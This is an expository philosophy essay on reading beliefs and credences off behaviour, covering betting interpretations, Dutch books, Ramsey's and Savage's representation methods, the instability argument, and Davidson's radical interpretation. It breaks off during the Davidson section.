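# Attributing beliefs from behaviour: bets, responses to sentences, and dispositions that shift

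## What does it mean to read a belief off behaviour?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. People attribute beliefs to one another mainly from what they say and do. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person's tendencies to act and speak determine what she believes. A simple case shows why this view is hard to defend. A woman says that it will rain tomorrow. A friend offers her a bet at even odds, in which she would win a dollar if it rains and lose a dollar if it stays dry, and she declines. Then she packs an umbrella for the next day. It is unclear from what she says and does whether she believes it will rain.

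Her remark suggests that she believes it will rain. Her refusal is evidence against this, since anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not should expect to gain from the bet. The umbrella seems to be evidence that she does believe it, although many people carry umbrellas on days when they expect to stay dry.

### Belief, credence and disposition

Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition, and one person may believe it while another doubts it. Calling something a belief doesn't imply that the person is unsure of it or has thought about it for long. Most of what an adult believes is mundane, such as that she has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006)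 points out that she can actively think about only a few of her beliefs at once.

A person can have a belief while she is asleep or thinking about something else. In this way, a belief resembles a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) describes a disposition as a conditional: if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to. The trigger is C coming about, and the manifestation is O entering S. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water, and it is just as soluble in a dry jar. Similarly, "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, as long as she would run one under some conditions.

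Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are usually measured by bets. A person's credence is the most, in dollars, that they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket on its being open. The same reasoning applies to the friend's offer. If the woman's credence in rain is *c*, the bet is worth an average of *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1 dollars to her, which is more than zero only when *c* is above 0.5. Taken at face value, her refusal means that her credence is 0.5 or lower. There is a long-running dispute over whether bets can reveal this much about belief.

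According to the Lockean thesis, believing something is having a credence in it above some threshold short of 1. Weatherson explains that the threshold has to fall short of 1 because people believe many things that they would not bet on at absurd odds. If belief required a credence of 1, a rational person would have very few beliefs. If the woman had refused to stake her house against a penny, nobody would have doubted her word about the rain. But she refused even odds, which are not absurd, and her credence in rain is 0.5 or lower. The threshold can't be below 0.5, since that would let her believe both that it will rain and that it won't. So on the Lockean thesis her refusal conflicts with her remark. Not everyone accepts a threshold. Someone holding one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still treat the matter as open, while believing outright,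 with less confidence, that her son is at school.

### Evidence of a belief, or the belief itself

Two claims about behaviour are easily confused. The evidential claim is that behaviour gives grounds for attributing a belief. The constitutive claim is that believing consists in being disposed to behave in the right ways. Hardly anyone disputes the evidential claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* treats the demand for behavioural evidence as nearly inescapable in both psychology and everyday talk about minds, and reserves the strict sense of "behaviorism" for stronger doctrines.

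The same entry calls the step from the evidential to the constitutive claim "short and in some ways appealing". A doctor reads a fever off a thermometer without supposing that the fever consists in the height of the mercury, because the thermometer measures the temperature of a body. With belief, it is less obvious what further thing the behaviour would be evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief imagines an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. All his dispositions to behave are normal by human standards, and nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems natural to credit him with the belief that American tax returns are normally due on April 15. If that is right even if his insides are nothing like a human brain, then his pattern of behaviour is enough to make it true that he has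 the belief.

The pattern has to include what a believer would do as well as what he does. A Muscovite in 1937 may believe that Stalin's purges are wrong and never show it. An American who never leaves home may believe that there is at least one church in Nice, and nothing she ever does will depend on it. A defender of the constitutive claim therefore appeals to dispositions. For example, the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed. Likewise, the remark, refusal and umbrella are only a small sample of what the woman with the umbrella would do if a stranger asked her about the weather, if she were planning a picnic, or if the friend offered better odds. An observer sees only the sample, but on the constitutive claim the belief is the whole set of things she does and would do, most of which never happen.

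### Five views of what belief is

Operationalism is the view that a concept means no more than the procedure by which people measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of it in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) uses length to explain his view that different operations define different concepts. Laying down a ruler and timing a light beam to the moon are different operations, so strictly there are two concepts of length. Bridgman let them share a name only because they give the same numbers where both apply. Asking the woman about rain and offering her a bet on it are also two operations, and in her case the results disagree. An operationalist can say that she has one attitude as measured by asking and another as measured by betting, and that the two do not conflict. But then it no longer makes sense to ask which one is her real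 opinion. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as extreme and outdated.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey was the first to work out a theory of credence in terms of choices and bets. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* denies that he was an operationalist, even though he wrote that a degree of belief "has no precise meaning unless we specify how it is to be measured". He started with the concept of belief as a cause of action, and then looked for a way to measure it.

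The form of behaviourism relevant here is analytical behaviourism, often associated with Gilbert Ryle. It is a thesis about meaning, which holds that words for mental states stand for behavioural tendencies and that one can and should translate them into descriptions of behaviour. On this view, saying that a man believes he has a dental appointment at two describes what he might do in various situations and implies nothing about his internal condition.

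A dispositionalist, who holds that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions, need not offer any such translation. In Schwitzgebel's version, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprise at finding none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. To believe is to match the stereotype closely enough and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Unlike older versions, which kept to outward behaviour, Schwitzgebel's includes feelings and inferences. This helps with the silent Muscovite, who condemns the purges in his thoughts.

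Interpretationism is the view that a system believes what the best interpretation of its behaviour says it believes. Its two best-known defenders are Donald Davidson, who starts from the sentences a speaker accepts, and Daniel Dennett. Dennett asks whether treating the system as acting rationally on beliefs and desires reveals a pattern that a physical description would miss. Suppose a woman boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food. The belief that a hurricane may be coming ties these acts together, and for Dennett there is nothing more to having that belief. David Lewis holds a related view, on which a person's beliefs are the ones that make best sense of her as a whole.

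According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in thought. The representation must, for instance, be available as a premise in reasoning and as a guide in working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an innate "language of thought". Other representationalists compare them to maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief reports that most philosophers of mind today largely accept representationalism. For a representationalist, the woman's remark and her umbrella are effects of a representation stored in her mind, and like other effects they can mislead us about their cause.

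### Why no single act reveals a belief

Taking an umbrella shows that someone expects rain only if she wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting soaked will leave it at home however sure she is of rain, and so will someone who thinks umbrellas don't keep water off. Roderick Chisholm pressed this point against behaviourists in 1957. Any account of what someone who expects rain will do has to mention what she wants and what else she believes, and those are mental states of the kind behaviourists had promised to translate into talk of behaviour. A behaviourist can't translate mental terms one at a time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviorism suggests that she might still paraphrase many of them together.

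Suppose that getting soaked would be ten times as bad for the woman as carrying the umbrella, and that the umbrella would keep her completely dry. Then carrying it is worthwhile whenever her credence in rain is above 0.1. If getting soaked would be only twice as bad, carrying it is worthwhile only when her credence is above 0.5. An observer who sees her pack the umbrella therefore cannot tell how high her credence must be without knowing how much she minds getting wet, and her packing it does not show that.

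Saying "It will rain" also shows what she believes only if she understands the words and means to be honest. She may have refused the bet for reasons other than her belief about the rain, such as a dislike of gambling or a suspicion that her friend has seen a better forecast.

At least two accounts of her therefore fit all three acts. On the first, her credence in rain is about 0.8, she said what she thought, she packed accordingly, and she doesn't gamble. On the second, her credence is about 0.3, which is low enough to refuse the bet and high enough to justify the umbrella, and her remark was small talk. More observations would help to choose between them. If she turned down every bet her friend could devise, including bets on a coin she knows to be loaded in her favour, that would support the first account. But the observer also has to interpret each new act in terms of what she wanted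 at the time, and so is always working out her beliefs and desires together.

### The instability argument

Desires and background beliefs can explain much of the variation in what people do. If the woman would take the bet for a penny but not for a month's salary, her attitude to money explains the difference, and her opinion about the rain can stay the same. Other variation is harder to explain. Suppose she would have accepted if her friend had written the offer on blue paper, or if she had just finished a word puzzle about summer holidays. The colour of the paper is an irrelevant cue because it has no bearing on whether it will rain or on what is at stake. If her tendency to accept or refuse changes with such cues, it is an unstable disposition. One can use such cases to argue against the constitutive claim.

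1. A person's dispositions to bet and to respond to sentences fix what she believes.
2. She has such a disposition only if her response survives changes in irrelevant cues.
3. Experiments show that people's responses often do not survive such changes.
4. So there is often no fact about what a person believes.

The argument depends on the constitutive claim. Someone who holds only the evidential claim will conclude from shifting responses that the responses are poor evidence of a belief the person still has. Similarly, a doctor whose thermometer readings jump about will distrust the readings but still think the patient has a temperature.

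That is why representationalists reject step 1. They take belief to consist in what the mind stores and how it uses it, and a cue may change which stored item is retrieved without changing what is stored. Some dispositionalists would also want step 1 reworded. Schwitzgebel counts surprise and private inference towards belief, so on his view bets and answers to questions only partly determine what someone believes. Davidson and Lewis accept something closer to step 1, but they hold that dispositions determine beliefs through the best interpretation of the whole person.

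Anyone who thinks that dispositions hold only "all else being equal" can challenge step 2. A man who believes there is beer in his fridge may not mention it to a thirsty guest if he is stingy, or if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such conditions excusing, meaning that the failure to respond does not count against the belief. But if the man denies having beer, and no outside pressure, misunderstanding or intention to lie explains the denial, Schwitzgebel does not excuse it, and the natural conclusion is that the man doesn't realise the beer is there. As far as there is a general difference, it is whether the lapse is confined to a narrow range of circumstances or is a sign of many more to come. It is not obvious whether a change of mind brought on by blue paper would be excused.

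Step 3 is a claim about evidence, and those who reject it question the reliability of the experiments. Some of the most striking experiments were on social priming, the claimed effect of incidental words, images or objects on later judgement or behaviour. Several well-known priming findings have failed to replicate.

One can also accept the first three steps and resist the conclusion. Schwitzgebel describes people who are "in between" believing and not believing because they have only some of the dispositions in the stereotype. Neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite accurate for such a person, but there are still facts about which dispositions she has. Davidson and Dennett already grant that there is sometimes no fact of the matter about what a person believes, because two incompatible interpretations may fit all of someone's behaviour equally well. That reason is unrelated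 to irrelevant cues. They could accept a conclusion like step 4 for some cases, though they might object to "often".

The psychologist Nick Chater comes close to accepting the conclusion. He holds that the mind is an improviser "unmoored from stable beliefs and desires", which makes up beliefs and desires on the spot to explain what a person has just done. In *Nick Chater’s The Mind is Flat*, a review of his book, Collins quotes him as saying that inner beliefs are no better as guides to human action than evil spirits and guardian angels. Collins adds that Chater came to this view reluctantly, because he thought too many experimental results no longer fitted the existing theories of reasoning and choice. Chater argues mainly against mental depth, the idea that a hidden store of beliefs lies beneath what people say and do. A representationalist has to answer that argument directly, but a dispositionalist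 never needed the hidden store and can give it up, so long as the pattern in what people say and do is steady enough to count as a belief.

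## Can degrees of belief be measured by bets?

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a credence as a kind of price. Suppose the woman with the umbrella must price a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Her friend will then decide whether she buys or sells the ticket at that price. If she regards $60 as fair, her credence in rain is 60/100, or 0.6. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, give the general form. A bet on a proposition has a price C and a stake S, the prize if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for someone willing to take either side, and her credence is C/S, assuming that the ratio is the same for every bet on the proposition that she finds fair.

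Letting the friend choose the side removes any reason to haggle. Suppose her credence is *c* and she names a price of 100*q* dollars. If *q* is higher than *c*, the friend can make her buy, and her expected loss is 100(*q* − *c*). If *q* is lower, the friend can make her sell, and her expected loss is 100(*c* − *q*). She avoids an expected loss only if *q* = *c*. This is a good argument for the procedure, but it assumes she already has a credence when she names the price. According to Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, de Finetti held that credences reduce to betting behaviour. If so, there is no earlier quantity for the price to match.

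### The Dutch book

Suppose she also puts a price of $60 on a ticket that pays $100 if it does not rain. The friend makes her buy both tickets for $120. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $20 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Prices that are too low also guarantee a loss. If she prices each ticket at $30, the friend buys both from her for $60, and she has to pay out $100. To avoid a guaranteed loss, her two prices must add up to exactly $100, which corresponds to the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

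The same trick works if she breaks the rule for adding probabilities. Suppose she prices a ticket on a home win at $30, one on a draw at $20, and one on "a win or a draw" at $60. The friend sells her the third ticket and buys the first two from her. She loses $10 whatever happens, because whenever she collects $100 on the third ticket, she owes $100 on one of the others. If her prices obey the laws of probability, no collection of these bets can guarantee her a loss. By her own credences, each ticket is then worth its price on average, so any collection has an average gain of zero, which would be impossible if it lost money in every case.

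None of this proves that people's credences are probabilities. On de Finetti's definition, the woman who prices both tickets at $60 has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The Dutch book is a criticism of those credences, so it assumes that she has them. Ramsey, who gave a Dutch book argument of his own, thought that such a person's choices would depend on how her options were described. That is the main problem, rather than the chance that she might meet a cunning friend. The two rain tickets together pay $100 whatever the weather, and she pays $120 for them, though she wouldn't pay $120 for an envelope containing $100.

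The argument also depends on her buying the second ticket after she has bought the first. She might think $60 is a fair price for either ticket alone but refuse to buy both, because she can see what the pair is worth. De Finetti's definition assumes that the fair price of a bet does not depend on which other bets she holds.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey set out his own method in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He thought that offering bets was basically sound but inexact, partly because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose the woman values a sum of money at the square root of the number of dollars, so that $100 is worth 10 units to her and $36 is worth 6. Her friend gives her the rain ticket. If her credence in rain is 0.6, the ticket is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units to her, and she would swap it for $36. If the friend had given her the ticket against rain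 instead, it would have been worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, or $16. Dividing these prices by $100 gives supposed credences of 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52, although her actual credences add up to 1.

De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, since the value of money is nearly proportional to the amount over a range of a few dollars. Ramsey wanted a method that did not need money at all. But a person's choice between gambles depends both on how likely she thinks each outcome is and on how much she wants it, and an observer knows neither. Ramsey assumed that she chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by her credence in it and adding the results. He compared this psychological assumption to Newtonian physics, which is useful although it is false.

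He began by looking for one proposition whose credence he could find without knowing what she wants. It has to be ethically neutral, meaning that she doesn't care in itself whether it is true. Whether a stranger's coin landed heads this morning would probably do. The friend picks two outcomes that she does not value equally, such as a trip to the sea next month and a day of ironing next month. He offers her a choice between two gambles:

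- the trip if the coin landed heads, and the ironing if it landed tails
- the ironing if it landed heads, and the trip if it landed tails

If she is indifferent, her credence in heads is one half. Let *h* be her credence in heads, *t* the value of the trip and *i* the value of the ironing. Her indifference means that *ht* + (1 − *h*)*i* = *hi* + (1 − *h*)*t*, which simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*t* − *i*) = 0. Since *t* and *i* differ, *h* must be ½. The friend has found her credence knowing only that she prefers one outcome to the other. This requires neutrality, because if she were fond of heads, the first gamble would have an extra attraction, and her indifference would no longer show that her credence is one half.

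We can now use the coin to build a scale of value. The friend assigns 0 to the ironing and 100 to the trip. These numbers are arbitrary, like the Celsius scale's 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. If she is indifferent between a concert for certain and a coin toss between the trip and the ironing, the concert is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a dinner and a coin toss between the trip and the concert, the dinner is worth 75. A walk that is as good as a coin toss between the concert and the ironing is worth 25. Ramsey's general rule compares differences in value. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then ½A + ½D = ½B + ½C, so A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D.

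With the scale in place, her friend can measure her credence in other propositions. Suppose she is indifferent between an outcome worth *a* for certain and a gamble that gives an outcome worth *b* if *p* is true and one worth *c* if it is false. If *P* is her credence in *p*, then *a* = *Pb* + (1 − *P*)*c*, and therefore

*P* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

If a certain dinner is exactly as good to her as a gamble that gives the trip if it rains tomorrow and the walk if it doesn't, her credence in rain is (75 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 50/75, or two thirds. The choice of scale makes no difference. If the friend had assigned 10 to the ironing and 210 to the trip, the dinner would have been worth 160 and the walk 60, and her credence would still be 100/150, or two thirds.

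Ramsey required the ratio to be the same for every set of outcomes that meets the condition. If the dinner, trip and walk give two thirds, and three other outcomes give one half, the method does not yield a credence. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes that Ramsey said little about what people believe when their ratios vary, or how to measure those beliefs. Critics also object to the first step, since someone might care a little about almost anything. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, proves a Ramsey-style theorem that does not require ethically neutral propositions.

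### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey listed conditions on preferences under which his method would work, and sketched a proof. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known result of this kind, a representation theorem, in 1954. Savage treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state the world might be in. He proved that if someone's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, there is a probability function *P* and a utility function *u* such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(outcome in *s*) over all states *s*. Only one *P* meets this requirement, and *u* is also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

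Some of the conditions look harmless. *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates a version of them as rules for choosing between bets. One rule is that nobody should choose a bet on A over a bet on "A or B". Another is that anyone who chooses a bet on A over a bet on B should also choose a bet on "A but not B" over a bet on "B but not A". The idea is that both original bets win if A and B are both true, so that case should not affect the choice.

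One way to get an exact number from preferences alone is to compare rain with a series of fair coin tosses. The woman would rather have a prize if it rains than the same prize if a coin lands heads, so her credence in rain is above 0.5. But she would rather have it if at least one of two tosses lands heads than if it rains, so her credence is below 0.75. More tosses narrow the range further, and because the prize is always the same, nobody has to know how much she values it. To reach a single number, however, she must have preferences about ever longer series of tosses. This is roughly why Savage needed a condition that lets one divide the possible states without end.

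The theorem shows that a person can be represented as having certain credences, but it does not follow that she has them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, credit this point to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, and add that one can infer that she has them only by assuming that having a credence consists in being representable in this way. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, which Jackson repeats, many people would leave the room rather than brush a cockroach off the desk, although they know that cockroaches are harmless. A theory that explains every choice by expected utility has to attribute this to either a belief that the cockroach might do harm or a strong desire to avoid touching it. It cannot allow that a person's disgust simply overrides what she believes and wants.

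The same choices can also be represented with different numbers. Lyle Zynda noted in 2000 that one could replace each probability *P* with 9*P* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and adjust the decision rule so that every choice stays the same. This affects some things people want to say about belief, even if it is only a change of units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. For example, a credence of 0.6 is three times a credence of 0.2, but on Zynda's scale the same two attitudes are 6.4 and 2.8, a ratio of about 2.3.

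Preferences leave degrees of belief open in a worse way if we drop Savage's strongest conditions. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which needs fewer of them, ranks propositions by how much a person would like them to be true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that someone's preferences can fit Jeffrey's theory perfectly and still not settle which of two propositions she thinks more likely, because a preference reflects a probability multiplied by a utility. Suppose a man would like it to snow, and set the value of learning nothing new at 0. Here are two accounts of him.

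| | Credence in snow | Value of snow | Credence in no snow | Value of no snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Second account | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −3 |

In both accounts, the gain from snow and the loss from no snow, each weighted by its credence, equal 1.2. If no other prospect is too terrible for him, one can adjust all his other credences and values in the same way without changing any of his preferences. So his preferences don't settle whether he thinks snow is likely.

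Savage rules this out by assuming that the person has preferences about every possible act, where an act is any rule that assigns outcomes to states. One such act gives her a perfectly dry picnic in every state, even those where it pours on the picnic. Elliott reports that philosophers widely regard such assumptions as the least plausible part of any representation theorem. Real people also break much milder conditions. For example, some choose one bet over another while putting a higher price on the one they turned down.

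### Believers who don't bet as they believe

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that credences are not dispositions to bet. Their most famous example is a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain he is looking at is Everest and not K2, but who has no preferences about anything. Asking him to price a ticket is pointless, because he does not care whether he wins or loses. In Ramsey's formula, *b* and *c* would be equal, so we would have to divide by zero. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that defines credence in terms of preference can be right.

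Other cases involve people with ordinary desires. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong will pay nothing for a ticket on a proposition she is sure of, and someone who enjoys the thrill will pay too much. Comparing bets with equal prizes may cancel out feelings about gambling itself, since she gambles either way, but people also care what they are gambling on. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky 1991) reports experiments that compared people's probability judgements with their choices between bets. People who considered themselves knowledgeable preferred to bet on their own judgement rather than on a chance event they thought equally likely, and they paid a significant premium to do so. A keen amateur forecaster who says that rain is 60% likely might therefore choose a bet on rain over a lottery with a 65% chance of winning. A strict defender of the betting definition can say that her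 credence was above 0.65 all along and she misreported it. But if she is just as keen to bet on her judgement when the bet is against rain, the same method will put her credence in no rain above 0.4. Her measured credences would then add up to more than 1, because her pride in her forecasting affects which bets she chooses.

Sometimes the value of the prize depends on the proposition itself. Suppose a man's credence is 0.2 that his country's currency will lose nine tenths of its value within a year. A ticket pays 100 units of the currency if this happens, but those units will then buy only as much as 10 units do now. He should give up at most about 0.2 × 10 = 2 units for the ticket, out of money he would otherwise spend today. De Finetti's ratio then gives a credence of 2/100 = 0.02, a tenth of the real figure.

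Offering a bet can also change the belief it is meant to measure. A friend who suddenly wants to bet heavily against rain may have seen a forecast, so someone offered that bet would be sensible to lower her credence in rain before naming a price. Ramsey recognised this problem in 1926 and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that alters the field.

A bet can also affect whether the proposition is true. Suppose a reluctant runner's credence that she will go running tomorrow is 0.3. She would happily pay much more than $30 for a bet that pays $100 if she goes, because the prize would almost certainly get her to go. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that this problem is fundamental. A person's credence in A can differ from her credence that A would be true if she bet on it, and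 her betting rate reflects the second credence. Keeping her stake secret from her would not help, because she can't choose a bet she doesn't know about.

### From defining credence to measuring it

Elliott grants that a person's actual preferences at a given moment do not always fix her credences at that moment. Some might answer Eriksson and Hájek that nobody could be as indifferent as the monk, who would surely rather see an end to suffering than get a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks this misses the point, because the man who hopes for snow has plenty of preferences and they still leave his credences open. But he denies that such cases refute every account that ties credence to preference, and he doubts that Ramsey or Savage ever thought preferences always fix credences. Both described how to measure belief in people who meet certain conditions, one of which is having some preferences.

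Elliott's own solution is to look at the preferences a belief would produce if the person wanted different things. Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, want nothing. Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.9 and Zed's is 0.3. New evidence would not reveal the difference, because whatever they learned, they would still want nothing. But suppose each came to want soup while his beliefs stayed the same, and had to choose between getting a bowl if the mountain is Everest and getting one if a fair coin lands heads. Zee would choose the mountain and Zed the coin.

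To show how this could work in general, Elliott describes a robot with two compartments, one for beliefs and one for desires. Engineers can keep the beliefs fixed while they put the desires into every possible state, recording what the robot would prefer each time. Any two different sets of credences will produce different records. If two sets assign different credences to *p*, then for some desires they will give the robot different preferences about the gamble in Ramsey's formula.

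I find it hard to see how to do this with a person.

The brain does not store beliefs and desires separately, so giving a monk desires might also change the beliefs that went with his calm. Elliott accepts that no human being fits any decision theory exactly, and he requires only inner states that fit one closely enough. His reply preserves the link between credence and preference, but it makes a credence depend on all the choices an inner state would lead to, given desires the person may never have. An observer who sees only what the person actually does cannot check all of those choices.

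The other cases are easier for an account of this kind. We can ask what the opponent of gambling would choose if she did not mind gambling. Ramsey's method handles the collapsing currency better than de Finetti's because Ramsey assigned values to complete outcomes, so 100 units after a collapse and 100 units without one count as different prizes. The runner remains a problem for anyone who equates her credence with her betting rate, but she is less of a problem for someone who uses bets only to measure credence. If we know how the bet affects her credence, we can correct for it, just as we can correct a temperature reading when a cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea.

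Jackson reports that epistemologists are less eager than they once were to define credences by bets or representation theorems, though she thinks both may still be useful, if imperfect, guides to people's credences. Many now treat a credence as something like ordinary confidence, which may be vague or incoherent. Eriksson and Hájek proposed taking credence as a basic notion that needs no definition, although Hájek has since given up that view. Philosophers can still get much of what they want from credences without defining them by bets or representation theorems. Weatherson's point about absurd odds, for instance, requires only that credences support dispositions to bet.

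Ramsey already held in 1926 that degrees of belief can be measured, and he treated belief as a cause of action. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the psychological reading of subjective probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Elliott still gives preferences a special role in accounting for numerical credences. Anyone who says that credence is just confidence has to explain why confidence should come in numbers, and why it makes sense to call one person twice as confident as another. Ramsey's formula offers an explanation. A credence of two thirds puts the value of a gamble two thirds of the way from its worse outcome to its better one, and distances along a scale of value can be compared.

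Whether betting prices define credences or only measure them matters for the instability argument. Suppose the woman prices the rain ticket at $60 when the offer is on white paper and at $45 when it is on blue. If her credence is her price, the paper has changed her credence from 0.6 to 0.45. If the price only measures her credence, the paper may have changed her mood, her liking for the bet or her attention to the prize without changing her opinion about rain. Her friend can investigate by using other outcomes in Ramsey's formula, such as dinners and walks, and by seeing whether she still packs the umbrella. If every method shows the same drop whenever there is blue paper in the room, it is hard to maintain that her opinion hasn't changed.

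## How does Davidson get from responses to sentences to beliefs?

An observer can learn what someone believes from a bet only if they both understand its terms the same way. When the friend offers the woman a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, he assumes that she means the same thing by "rain" as he does. Donald Davidson thought that a theory of belief has to explain how the friend could know this. He asked how someone could work out what a speaker believes, wants and means from evidence that presupposes none of these things, a task he called radical interpretation.

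Davidson adapted his method from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has learned. The linguist puts a sentence to a speaker in various circumstances and records whether she assents or dissents. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, explain that Quine's translator may use only the speaker's dispositions to respond verbally to stimulation. If two translation manuals fit all of those dispositions equally well, Quine thought there was no further fact about which was right.

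In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) starts from holding true, the attitude of taking a sentence to be true. Assent and honest assertion are signs of it. An interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what the sentence means or which belief it expresses. Davidson claims only that this one simple attitude can serve as evidence for all the others. He does not claim to reduce the mind to behaviour, since holding true is itself a mental attitude.

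### The circle of belief and meaning

Suppose the woman speaks only Hungarian and her friend doesn't know a word of it. She looks out of the window and says "Esik" ("It's raining"). He knows neither what she believes nor what the word means. If he knew one, he could work out the other, since, as Davidson puts it, "sentence held true plus interpretation equals belief". Ramsey used an ethically neutral proposition to solve the similar problem of separating belief from desire, but Davidson admits that he has no equally neat trick for separating belief from meaning.

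Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. This holds the speaker's beliefs roughly fixed, so the interpreter can work out what the speaker's sentences mean.

1. He notes that she says "Esik", or nods when he says it, on several occasions when rain is falling outside, and shakes her head on dry days.
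2. He assumes that she can see the weather as well as he can, and so believes on the wet days that it is raining.
3. He infers, tentatively, that "Esik" is true when she says it if and only if it is raining near her at that time.
4. He concludes that when she says "Esik" today, she believes that it is raining.

Without step 2, he could just as well suppose that "Esik" means that it is snowing, and that she mistakes rain for snow every time. That hypothesis fits everything she has said, but charity rules it out because it makes her consistently wrong about something in plain view.

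Charity allows for mistakes. Suppose she says "Esik" on a dry afternoon while a neighbour's hose is spraying the window. The friend can see why anyone in her position would think it was raining, so he keeps his translation and attributes a false belief to her. Lepore and Ludwig note that Davidson later divided charity into two principles. Under the Principle of Correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the features of the world that he would respond to in her position. Under the Principle of Coherence, he interprets her attitudes as largely rational, given everything else she says and does. Davidson also gives some kinds of agreement more weight. For example, agreement about what anyone can observe matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred.

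Davidson wants a theory of truth like that of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, which derives the conditions under which a sentence is true from the sentence's parts. A list of translated sentences wouldn't be enough, because a speaker can produce endlessly many. If the woman holds two sentences joined by "és" true exactly when she holds each one true, "és" probably means "and". The friend can then interpret combinations he has never heard.

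Davidson argues that without charity, the assumption that a speaker is mostly right, nobody could find her intelligible. That shows only that an interpreter has to assume charity. To conclude that speakers really are mostly right, Davidson needs a further premise, which Lepore and Ludwig call his fundamental assumption. It holds that the radical interpreter's position is basic, so whatever he must assume about belief is part of what belief is. This is a version of the constitutive claim. A representationalist, who takes beliefs to be stored in the head, will object that a speaker could have beliefs that no interpreter could work out.

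### Preferring one sentence true

Knowing which sentences a speaker holds true turned out to be too little evidence for interpreting her. The meaning of a word like "infection" depends heavily on what she counts as evidence of infection, and yes-or-no attitudes don't show that. The interpreter has to see how far her confidence in one sentence rises when her confidence in another does, so he needs to know her credences. Holding a sentence true also has no direct connection with action. Nobody can tell that she holds it true without assuming something about her aims, such as that she means to be honest.

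The theory of meaning depends on decision theory for credences and aims. But an experimenter who offers someone a choice between described options assumes that he knows what the descriptions mean to her, so decision theory also depends on the theory of meaning, and neither can come first. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson tries to get both from a single kind of evidence, a speaker's preference for one sentence to be true rather than another. The friend might learn that the woman would rather have "Süt a nap" true than "Esik" before he knows what either sentence means.

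Ramsey's gambles are no use here, since the friend can't tell that a Hungarian sentence describes a gamble until he has interpreted a good deal of Hungarian. Jeffrey's decision theory does without them, and Davidson puts uninterpreted sentences in place of the propositions it ranks. The central axiom concerns two sentences *s* and *t* that the speaker is certain are not both true, though she gives some credence to one or the other:

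des(*s* or *t*) = [P(*s*)des(*s*) + P(*t*)des(*t*)] / [P(*s*) + P(*t*)].

Here des is desirability and P is credence. The desirability of a sentence is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Davidson's example is "The agent bets one dollar". Suppose she ends up four dollars ahead if the next card is a club and loses her dollar otherwise. If her credence in a club is ¼ and each dollar counts as 1, the sentence has a desirability of ¼ × 4 − ¾ × 1 = 0.25.

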